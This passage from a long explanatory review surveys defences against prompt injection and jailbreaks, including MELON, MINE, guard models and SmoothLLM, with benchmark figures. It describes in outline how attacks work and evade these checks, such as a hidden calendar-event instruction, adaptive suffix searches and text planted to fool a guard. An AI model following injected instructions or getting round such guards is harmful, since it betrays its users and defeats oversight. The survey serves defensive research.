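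Known-answer detection tests whether a text stops a model from following a trivial instruction. Before the assistant summarises the email, the application sends the email to a model with an instruction such as "Repeat the word 'marigold' and ignore the text below." If the reply contains "marigold", the application treats the email as clean. If it doesn't, the model has probably followed an instruction in the email instead, and the application blocks the email. The method needs no examples of attacks because it checks for the effect of an injection rather than for particular wording.

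The check works only if an injection makes the model abandon the task it already has. The Teapot email might not do this, since it requests a calendar event in addition to the user's task. A model could repeat "marigold", pass the check and then follow the email's instruction while doing the real task. Chen and colleagues found that when an attacker simply appends an instruction to the data, models usually carry out both tasks.

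Where the application puts the check also matters. Zhu and colleagues left the method out of their AgentDojo comparison because they considered a version that adds the secret question to the user's own prompt. In that version, the application can detect the injection only from the agent's final answer, when the agent may already have sent money or deleted a file. Running a separate check before the main task avoids this problem but requires an extra model call. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier benchmark work, simple detectors of this kind either missed existing attacks or made the system less useful. A later version of the method fine-tunes the detecting model, so it is no longer training-free.

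### Running the agent twice

MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues introduced, relies on a difference between an agent doing its job and one that an attacker has hijacked. A working agent's next action depends on what the user asked. A hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the text it has just read, so it would do much the same thing for any user. The defence checks for this in four steps:

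1. The agent reads the email and proposes its next tool calls, such as creating a calendar event.
2. A second copy receives the same email without the user's request. A neutral prompt tells it to summarise the content and carry out any instructions it finds.
3. The software stores every tool call the second copy makes, in case the first copy obeys the injection at a later step.
4. An embedding model turns the tool calls from both copies into lists of numbers. If any pair has a cosine similarity above 0.8, the software stops the agent before it acts.

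With the Teapot email, the second copy would create the event because the email contains that instruction. If the first copy also tries to create it, the calls match and the software raises an alarm. If the first copy only writes a summary, there is no match and the user gets the summary. MELON therefore raises no alarm when an injection fails, whereas a detector that scans the email itself would interrupt the task either way.

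On AgentDojo, MELON reduced average attack success on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. Adding task repetition raised that share to 76.29%, with attack success at 0.32%. MELON requires no training, but it isn't strictly zero-shot because it gives the second copy two worked examples of how to behave. It also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

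Nine of the 97 ordinary tasks set off false alarms on GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, which is fair, but it means the assistant could not work through a to-do list that a user keeps online.

MELON also misses attacks that don't need a tool call. In 73% of the 66 successful attacks that the researchers examined, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. If the lunch email told the assistant to give the wrong day in its summary, MELON would have no suspicious tool call to compare.

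The word "provable" in the paper's subtitle refers to an extended version of the defence that uses many neutral prompts. Let n be the number of prompts, θ the alarm threshold, and μ the average similarity between the two copies' actions under attack. If the comparisons are independent and μ is above θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). With 100 prompts, an average similarity of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can lower the average similarity to θ or below. The AgentDojo results come from the ordinary version, which uses a single neutral prompt.

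### Measuring drift from a clean copy

The detector from Sekar and colleagues, called ZEDD, compares a suspect text with a clean version of it. Its fine-tuned encoder turns each text x into a list of numbers f(x), and the drift between the two texts is

Drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖).

Identical texts have a drift of 0. Adding the Teapot instruction to the lunch email should increase its drift from the original, and ZEDD flags the pair if the drift exceeds a threshold.

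The test used 51,603 pairs of emails adapted from the LLMail-Inject dataset, half of them containing an injection. Accuracy ranged from 90.75% to 95.55% across four encoders. The reported false alarm rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%, but they are inconsistent with the other results. For the encoder with the lowest accuracy, the reported accuracy and detection rate imply a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, not the reported 1.7%.

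ZEDD's bigger problem is that it needs a clean copy of each email. The test supplies one, but a real assistant has no earlier version to compare with the email it receives. The threshold is also set to flag about half of all pairs, which suits a test set where half are attacks. In an inbox of 10,000 emails with ten injections, a detector with even a 3% false alarm rate would flag about 300 clean emails and at most ten injected ones.

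### Keeping only the relevant passages

Another approach is to remove whatever the user's question doesn't need. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) filters text by how close it is in meaning to the question, without trying to detect attacks. If the user asks "When is the team lunch?", the sentence about Friday is closer to the question than the sentence about a calendar event called Teapot. The filter keeps the first and, ideally, drops the second before the model sees it.

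MINE splits the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters and uses an encoder to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers. It then looks for the set of passages C that gives the highest value of

MI(q, C) − α Var(C).

The first term measures how much the set has in common with the question q, and the second measures how much its passages differ from one another. The first term is called mutual information, but it is calculated as −½ log(1 − s²), where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the set's average, so in practice it is a similarity score. Trying every set would take too long, so the program gives each passage a weight and adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps. It keeps the five highest-weighted passages from a short text, or forty from a long one, and prompts the model to answer from these alone.

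The main tests used 694 questions, each with a short text and a version expanded to about 4,000 words. On the short texts, MINE reduced average attack success on Llama 3.1 70B from 70.5% to 0.6% and raised accuracy from 39.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on clean texts was 92.2% with the filter and 92.5% without it. Keeping only the five passages most similar to the question let through 7.6% of attacks, so the variance term helps. However, the researchers set α to 0.4 after seeing which value worked best against the attacks in one of their tests, so MINE is not strictly zero-shot, although it needs no training.

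The filter relies on the user's request naming a topic. "Summarise this email" doesn't name one, so the filter has little to match. MINE may also split code, tables and other structured data badly. InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, required changes to how MINE splits, selects and orders passages. With these changes, attack success on Llama 3.1 70B was 2.06%, compared with 96.50% undefended, but the share of responses in a valid format fell from 98.80% to 90.20%.

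Phan and colleagues report that MINE is "the only usable defense" against an attacker who knows its algorithm and all its settings. The attacker disguises the instruction as relevant text and places it at two points in the document. Each cell in the table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly, followed by attack success.

| Defence | Short texts, fixed attacks | Short texts, adaptive attack | Long texts, fixed attacks | Long texts, adaptive attack |
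|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% / 70.5% | 13.7% / 90.2% | 29.9% / 75.5% | 2.9% / 98.9% |
| Task repetition | 68.2% / 29.4% | 80.0% / 16.3% | 69.9% / 25.5% | 58.5% / 39.8% |
| MELON | 30.2% / 14.2% | 9.8% / 16.6% | 22.7% / 11.5% | 0.9% / 8.7% |
| MINE | 91.9% / 0.6% | 85.5% / 4.8% | 89.3% / 0.4% | 65.1% / 23.2% |

On long texts, the adaptive attack lowered MINE's accuracy by 24 points and succeeded almost a quarter of the time. MINE still did better than task repetition, but task repetition answered 80% of the questions correctly on short texts, so it seems usable there. On those texts it did better than it had against the fixed attacks, probably because the adaptive attack targeted MINE's filter. The comparison doesn't show how well the other defences would work against attackers who had studied them.

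The test of MINE is also narrow. It covers one attack design and one target model, and the researchers don't state a query budget. An attacker who could try hundreds of disguises for each document might do considerably better.

### Google's tests on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against attackers that searched automatically for effective injections. In the test setup, a user asks Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation that contains an instruction telling Gemini to copy the user's passport number into the shared event. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

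In every scenario the researchers tried, at least one of three search methods found an injection that worked against the undefended model in over 70% of conversations. One method, TAP, reached close to 100% in nearly every scenario. With two of the methods, an attacker could produce a highly successful injection for less than $10. These figures are for the model alone, without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

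Four of the eight defences changed the prompt: worked examples of injections, spotlighting with interleaved markers, paraphrasing the retrieved text, and a warning at the end of the prompt. The researchers first tested these defences against injections that the search had developed against undefended Gemini. The examples, spotlighting and paraphrasing helped only marginally, while the warning helped much more.

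Shi and colleagues attribute the warning's advantage over the worked examples mainly to its position after the untrusted text. This fits the good results Chen and colleagues got from text in the same position. But the warning also included an instruction to Gemini not to reveal private information, which the attack was designed to extract, so its wording probably helped too. Such a warning could interfere when a user wants to share a passport number, for example with a travel agent.

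The researchers then let the attackers search for attacks that worked against Gemini with each defence in place. They tested eight defences against three search methods, and the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search misleading feedback without making the model much safer, so a fair test should include both kinds of attack. Stronger adaptive attacks have since had more success against spotlighting, task repetition and MELON.

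### Tests with too few kinds of injection

A defence can also look stronger than it is when it is tested on only one kind of injected task. Jia and colleagues criticise the developers of two trained defences, StruQ and SecAlign, for relying mainly on an injection that asks the model to print one fixed phrase. On that test, the GCG attack scored 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, where 1 means the model always completes the injected task. On Jia and colleagues' two benchmarks, which use more varied tasks, GCG scored at least 0.80 against StruQ on both, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Microsoft's tests of spotlighting have the same weakness, because every injection asked for a keyword.

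Detectors have a similar problem with summary scores. Many papers report the AUC, which measures how reliably a detector gives injected texts higher scores than clean ones. A detector with an AUC of 1.00 scores every injected text above every clean one, but it still needs a threshold to decide what to block. Attention Tracker, a detector that reads the model's internal attention patterns, had an AUC of 1.00 on one benchmark but missed 69% of injections at its actual threshold. It missed every injection that Jia and colleagues optimised against it.

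They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give system instructions priority over text from other sources. A combination of simple, handwritten techniques scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. The model kept its general abilities, but it often followed the injected instructions.

### Training models to resist injections

In response to its own results, Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections produced by its automated attackers. Shi and colleagues say this made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its general ability, though they still recommend other defences around it. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so greater capability alone does not protect a model.

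The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears in trained models. Fixed attacks reportedly had single-digit success rates against Meta-SecAlign, an openly available model fine-tuned to ignore injections, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on much stronger injections. When an attacker had up to 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, attacks succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. The researchers considered this comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a far larger model with several proprietary safeguards.

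## Can a model judge harm in requests and answers without examples?

An operator can ask a second model, called a guard, whether a request or an answer is harmful, and block the text if the reply is yes. The guard may be another copy of the target model or a different model. It runs in a separate call, whereas with safety instructions one model reads the attack and writes the answer in the same call.

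### Asking whether an answer is harmful

Phute and colleagues designed LLM Self Defense to check answers in three steps:

1. The target model answers the user's message, and the software holds the answer back.
2. The software puts the answer in a fresh prompt, leaves out the user's message, and asks whether the text contains harmful content.
3. The guard replies with a fixed phrase meaning yes or no. A yes blocks the answer.

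To test the method, the researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 by framing requests as hypothetical or fictional. For harmful answers from Llama 2, they had the model continue text that already seemed to agree to the request. The continuations often kept the agreeable tone without containing anything harmful, so they picked out explicitly harmful ones by hand. Each model then checked its own answers and the other model's.

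| Guard | Source of answers | Harmful answers caught, question first | Harmful answers caught, question last | False alarms, question first | False alarms, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

With the question after the text, each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers, missing one of 50, but this sample is too small to estimate the true rate precisely. The order made a much bigger difference to Llama 2's false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. A model processes text from start to finish, so a question about harm at the beginning affects how it processes everything after it.

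Phute and colleagues write that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but they tested it on explicitly harmful answers chosen by hand, which are easier to recognise than borderline ones. None of the answers came from the optimised-suffix attack GCG, which they tried to reproduce but could not because the search did not converge. Even with the better word order, Llama 2 would have blocked more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

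### Why a fresh prompt helps

A jailbreak is designed to influence what the target model writes next. A model that has begun its answer by agreeing tends to continue that way because this keeps the text coherent. A fresh prompt removes the jailbreak and gives the guard a different task, to which a persona or fictional story is irrelevant. The harm may also be plainer in the answer than in a disguised request.

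Judging harm in a fresh prompt can help even when that prompt still contains the attack. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) added GCG suffixes to 100 harmful instructions. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna 7B, 89% on Mistral 7B and 45% on Llama 2. With an unmodified Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-4 as the guard, the rate fell to nearly zero. As a guard, Vicuna therefore recognised harmful requests that it would have answered as the target. Ding and colleagues found the same gap between recognising and refusing harmful requests with semantic attacks.

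Brown and colleagues conclude that a suffix makes a model comply without damaging its ability to classify the request. But the four guards they tested may have been reacting partly to the strange string rather than to the harm. The guards flagged at most 2% of plain harmless requests, but when the researchers added a suffix trained to attack Vicuna, GPT-4 flagged 68% and the other three flagged every request. These figures need some caution because Microsoft's Azure filter also appears to have flagged every harmless request with a suffix, yet it caught only about 3% of the harmful ones.

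### Checking the request, its intent or the answer

A guard that reads the request can block it before the target model runs, but it has to read whatever the attacker wrote. A guard that reads the answer is harder for the attacker to influence, but the user has to wait for the complete answer, and the operator pays to generate answers that are then blocked. Reading both gives the guard the most context but costs the most to run. Brown and colleagues tested all three arrangements against suffixes aimed only at the target, and attack success was close to zero in each.

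A guard can also identify the user's aim before it judges a request. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, compared two prompts for a guard that reads requests. With the direct prompt, the guard has to quote any part of the request that breaks its safety policies or shows an intention to jailbreak, and reply "No" if there is none. With the intent prompt, it has to summarise the request's true aim in one sentence, then judge that summary. The intent prompt contains two worked examples, one of them a harmful request, so only the direct prompt is strictly zero-shot.

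SelfDefend sends each request to the target model and the guard at the same time, and holds back the target's answer until the guard replies "No", meaning it found nothing harmful. If the guard finds something harmful, the user receives a refusal that quotes it. Wang and colleagues tested the system against ten attacks, using the same model as target and guard. The table averages their results and includes 805 ordinary prompts.

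| Model | Guard prompt | Attack success | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No guard | 65.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 59.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 23.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | No guard | 31.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4 | Intent | 9.4% | 97.0% |

The direct prompt barely protected GPT-3.5 but worked best on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the direct prompt depends more on the model's own ability to spot harm, while summarising the intent helps a weaker model reason. Summarising did not always help, since DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, still succeeded against GPT-3.5 71% of the time with the intent prompt.

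The operator has to pay for an extra call to the guard, but running it in parallel with the target avoids most of the delay, because the guard's "No" usually arrives before the target has written much. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, more than 95% of ordinary prompts took no longer than without the guard. For GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, the share was about 80%.

### Rewriting a harmful answer

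A system can also try to repair a harmful answer instead of blocking it. In self-refinement, the target model criticises its answer and then writes a new one, repeating both steps if necessary. *Break the Breakout* (Kim and Cho, 2025) tested this on Zephyr and Starling, two open 7-billion-parameter models with little safety training. One round reduced the attack success rate from 79.7% to 5.3% on Zephyr and from 74.1% to 2.0% on Starling. With a self-reminder instead, the rates were 64.4% and 48.8%.

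Most of the remaining failures occurred during rewriting, when the model processed the original jailbreak again and followed its instructions. Kim and Cho put the jailbreak and the harmful answer inside JSON, a format for structured data, so that the model would be less likely to treat them as instructions. The attack success rate after one round then fell to 1.8% on Zephyr and 0.5% on Starling.

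These experiments provide little evidence on whether a model can judge harm, because a separately trained classifier decided which answers needed rewriting. Kim and Cho then told the model in the prompt that the answer was harmful and asked what was wrong with it, because models with little safety training might otherwise defend their answers as what the user wanted. They used the same classifier to measure attack success. If it mistook a harmful answer for a safe one, the system left the answer unchanged and the evaluation counted it as a successful defence.

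The rewritten answers may be more useful than a blunt refusal, since the prompt asks the model to explain the risks and suggest a harmless alternative. GPT-4 rated Starling's rewritten answers as good as or better than Llama 2's in nearly 78% of comparisons. Kim and Cho also asked three people to compare answers but considered the results unreliable because the raters agreed so little.

### Giving the guard a written policy

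A model asked only whether a text is "harmful" has to decide what the word means. One answer in a public safety dataset recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The dataset labels the answer "safe", but Suleymanov and colleagues argue that it breaks a published safety policy against presenting false information as fact. An operator can settle such cases by giving the model a written policy to apply.

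Their system, CourtGuard, searches a set of policy documents for the passages most similar to the answer under review. One copy of a model then argues that the answer is dangerous, and another defends it, for two rounds by default. A third copy reads the debate and gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaches of the policy and one for the practical risk of harm. The software adds them:

Total = policy score + practical score.

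A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. An answer that clearly breaks a rule (3) but could hardly cause real harm (1) is therefore borderline.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested whether CourtGuard could apply an unfamiliar policy by replacing its safety documents with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. Without retraining, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for its underlying model, a difference too small to show much. In a second test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases. The expert reviewed its reasoning and verdicts instead of deciding each case independently, which may have made agreement more likely.

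The debate may contribute less to accuracy than the choice of policy. On the JailJudge dataset, CourtGuard's accuracy with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when the researchers added a second policy document. One round of debate scored 89.3%, slightly better than two rounds. With Llama 3 70B and only the first policy, CourtGuard scored 82.3%, slightly below the 83.3% of a simpler version that retrieved no policy.

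OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that follow whatever policy a developer gives them at the time of use. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers provide their own categories, definitions and thresholds. OpenAI fine-tuned the models for this task, so they are not training-free.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these safeguard models with models not specially trained as guards. In its hardest test, the models received several policies at once, and a result counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' messages, GPT-5 did slightly better, with an F1 score of 81.0% against 79.3% for the larger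 safeguard model. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) A strong general model can therefore apply a new policy about as well as a smaller specialised one, although all these models often failed when given several policies at once.

### Prompted and trained guards on the same data

Wang and colleagues tested different guards on the same requests, so the results can be compared. The next table covers the prompts aimed at GPT-4 and averages the results over the ten attacks. Llama Guard is a series of trained guards from Meta. The tuned SelfDefend guards are copies of Llama 2 7B that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts about nearly 39,000 opening messages. Those messages come from an older collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

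| Guard | Training as a guard | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct prompt | No | 93% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4, intent prompt | No | 85% | 0.5% |
| SelfDefend, tuned, direct prompt | Yes | 76% | 3.1% |
| SelfDefend, tuned, intent prompt | Yes | 82% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard | Yes | 34% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 60% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 73% | 1.4% |

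GPT-4 did best despite having no training as a guard, but it is also much more capable than the other models in the table. On the prompts aimed at GPT-3.5, Llama Guard 3 again caught 73%, while GPT-3.5 itself caught 68% with the intent prompt and only 12% with the direct one. An unmodified model can therefore do much worse than a small trained guard. Few of the ordinary prompts resemble harmful requests, which makes false alarms look rare.

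Suleymanov and colleagues compared guards on answers instead of requests. Three people labelled the answers, which came from eight kinds of attack and a set of ordinary instructions. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless answer that the guard classified as harmful.

| Guard | Harmful answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, simple prompt | 21% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b, simple prompt | 68% | 23% |
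| gpt-oss-20b, prompt that asks for reasoning | 79% | 21% |
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b, one round | 96% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90% | 7% |
| WildGuard (trained) | 94% | 15% |
| JailJudge (trained) | 81% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (trained) | 79% | 17% |

CourtGuard caught the most harmful answers, and JailJudge's fine-tuned guard raised the fewest false alarms. People labelled the answers according to a safety policy from the industry group MLCommons. CourtGuard could look up that policy, and OpenAI's model received a prompt based on it, so both had an advantage over guards that relied on built-in definitions of harm. Across eight other datasets, labelled by various standards, the differences were small. CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, while WildGuard and a single Llama 3 70B with a reasoning prompt both averaged 86%.

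Trained guards usually need less computation. CourtGuard makes five model calls per answer for two rounds of debate, and Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay. OpenAI also describes gpt-oss-safeguard as too slow and computationally demanding to run easily on all of a platform's content. It uses small classifiers to choose what a similar internal model examines, and sometimes that model checks content after the user has seen it. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from a policy.

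Delay also depends on whether the guard runs in parallel with the target model. The tuned SelfDefend guards added an average of 0.03 to 0.08 seconds when protecting Llama 2, compared with 0.26 to 0.51 seconds for the three Llama Guards. But SelfDefend ran in parallel with the target, while the target had to wait for Llama Guard to finish. An operator could run Llama Guard in parallel too.

### Shared blind spots

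A guard made from the target model may miss the same attacks as the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 as the target answered 33 of 100 prompts written by PAIR, the attack in which a second model drafts and revises jailbreaks. As a guard with the intent prompt, GPT-4 let 21 of the 100 through. Eighteen of those 21 also worked on the target, compared with the roughly seven (33% of 21) expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated.

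A guard built on a different model still missed prompts that GPT-4 answered. The tuned Llama 2 guard with the intent prompt missed 19 of the PAIR prompts, and GPT-4 answered all 19. That guard was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so it may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. PAIR may also have softened some requests so much that most models would detect little harm in them.

The failures overlapped much less on harmful questions in Bengali. As a guard, GPT-4 missed 30.4% of these questions, perhaps because it recognised harm less reliably in Bengali. As the target, it gave unsafe answers to 7.6%. Both protections failed on 1.9%, close to the 2.3% expected if the failures were independent. A second copy of the same model can therefore add protection, but how much depends on the attack.

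### Attacks on the guard

An attacker who knows about the guard can also try to fool it. Brown and colleagues optimised suffixes against the target and the guard together. When Vicuna was both target and guard, and the guard read only the request, up to 59% of attacks succeeded, compared with 95% without a guard and almost zero when the attacker ignored the guard. GPT-4 was harder to fool as a guard. When it read both the request and Vicuna's answer, no version of the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

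An attacker can target a guard that reads only the answer, even though the attacker doesn't write the answer, by asking the target model to include text aimed at the guard. This raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 67% when Vicuna was both target and guard, and from 1% to 21% with Llama 2. When the guard also read the request, the rates fell to 21% and 6%. Brown and colleagues say these are not the strongest possible attacks, so the true risk may be higher.

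Wang and colleagues used GCG to attack several guards directly. It bypassed the LLM Self Defense prompt 99% of the time and the original Llama Guard 100% of the time, but the tuned SelfDefend guards only 8% to 9% of the time. The test appears to have sent the attack text straight to the guard. In normal use of LLM Self Defense, an attacker would first have to get the target model to repeat that text in its answer.

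Wang and colleagues attribute their guards' resistance to attacks to identifying the harmful part or intention before giving a verdict. The intent version held up better when the attacker used separate strings against the guard and the target in one prompt, with GCG succeeding against the tuned system 32% of the time with the direct prompt and 4% with the intent prompt.

Training a guard to follow policies does not necessarily make it better at ignoring instructions in the text it reads. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user's message was designed to make the model write a phrase that its system prompt prohibited. The original gpt-oss-20b resisted 63.9% of the time, and the safeguard version resisted 51.2% of the time. OpenAI does not know why the safeguard models tended to do worse. The test used ordinary chat instead of classification, but an attacker can put similar instructions in a request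 that the guard checks.

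## Can altering or measuring the text of a prompt defeat an attack?

An attacker can mislead a guard that judges meaning. Other defences treat the prompt simply as a string of text. Some measure how unusual the string is, while others change it before the model answers, in the hope that the attack depends on its exact wording. Researchers designed most of these defences against optimised suffixes, gibberish strings that often stop working after a few small changes. Two of these, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated conditions.

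### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x made of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1/5,000, as might happen with gibberish, it is 5,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

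Ordinary text can partly hide a suffix from this filter. A prompt with twenty tokens of ordinary text and twenty of gibberish has a perplexity of only about 316. A windowed filter therefore measures short stretches of the prompt separately, so a stretch entirely of gibberish would still score 5,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on five open models against GCG, the gradient-based suffix search. They set each filter's threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so they needed no example suffixes. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one.

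However, the filters flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to a second defence instead of rejecting them.

They then changed GCG to search for suffixes that were both effective and easy to predict, but had difficulty achieving both. When the search gave enough weight to low perplexity for prompts to pass the plain filter almost every time, only 20% passed the windowed filter, and the suffix was about as effective as no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised average attack success from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts passing a ten-token window from 17% to 32%. These results partly reflect the weakness of search methods in 2023, and the researchers warn that better methods could change them.

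An attacker can also avoid the filter by writing fluent prose. Shi and colleagues set a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 to flag 1% of harmless texts, and the best injection attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their three search methods produce natural language, which causes no significant spike in perplexity.

### Rewording the prompt or splitting its tokens

In a paraphrasing defence, another model restates the prompt, which should change the exact characters of an attack suffix. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT for this. The table shows how often three open models complied with a harmful request.

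| Model | With a GCG suffix | With a suffix, after paraphrasing | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, so the models complied with harmful requests about as often as they did without it. Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca, which answered most harmful requests even without the suffix. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca received the refusal instead.

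Paraphrasing lowered scores on ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT answering some prompts instead of rewording them. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can attack it directly. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the researchers found a prompt that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string.

Retokenisation is a milder change that keeps every character but splits the text into tokens differently. For example, the model might receive "study" and "ing" instead of the single token "studying". A suffix that depends on a particular sequence of tokens may then fail. Randomly skipping 40% of the merges that normally build longer tokens reduced attack success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but Falcon's rate rose from 70% to 78%.

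The same change raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, so disrupting a prompt can weaken refusals as well as attacks. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse text split in the normal way and are worse at refusing it when the splits change.

### Voting over damaged copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the results:

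1. The software makes N copies and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or replace one continuous patch.
2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. The software takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the software has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Using two copies with 10% of their characters changed lowered these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. Using more than six copies with scattered replacements lowered both below 1%.

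For their main comparison of attacks, the researchers tried many combinations of the number of copies and the amount of damage, and reported the best one. Those results are not strictly zero-shot, because the researchers used the test attacks to choose the settings. A separate test fixed the settings at ten copies and 5% damage. The table averages the results of this separate test over Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and includes PAIR, an attack whose prompts are fluent.

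| Defence | PAIR success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 23.75% |
| Removing words not in a dictionary | 53% | 3.75% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.75% | 0.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 21.25% | 0.75% |

SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter both stopped nearly all GCG attacks. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, but 47% of PAIR's attacks still worked on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4.

Random damage also makes ordinary questions harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced in a patch, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, it fell from 33.8% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Heavier damage can make the model reply that the question is meaningless, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count that reply as a jailbreak.

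### The SmoothLLM guarantee

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on the suffix being fragile. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails when at least k of its characters have changed and works when fewer have. Let α be the probability that one damaged copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

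Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. A tie counts in the defence's favour, so five of ten copies are enough. The table shows how the vote magnifies whatever happens to a single copy.

| Chance that one copy breaks the attack (α) | Defence succeeds with 10 copies | Defence succeeds with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | Less than 0.001% |

Extra copies help when most of them break the attack, but they make the result worse when most don't.

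To find α, suppose that a prompt has m characters, mₛ of them in the suffix, and that the software selects M characters to replace. The probability that exactly i of these are in the suffix is

C(mₛ, i) C(m − mₛ, M − i) / C(m, M).

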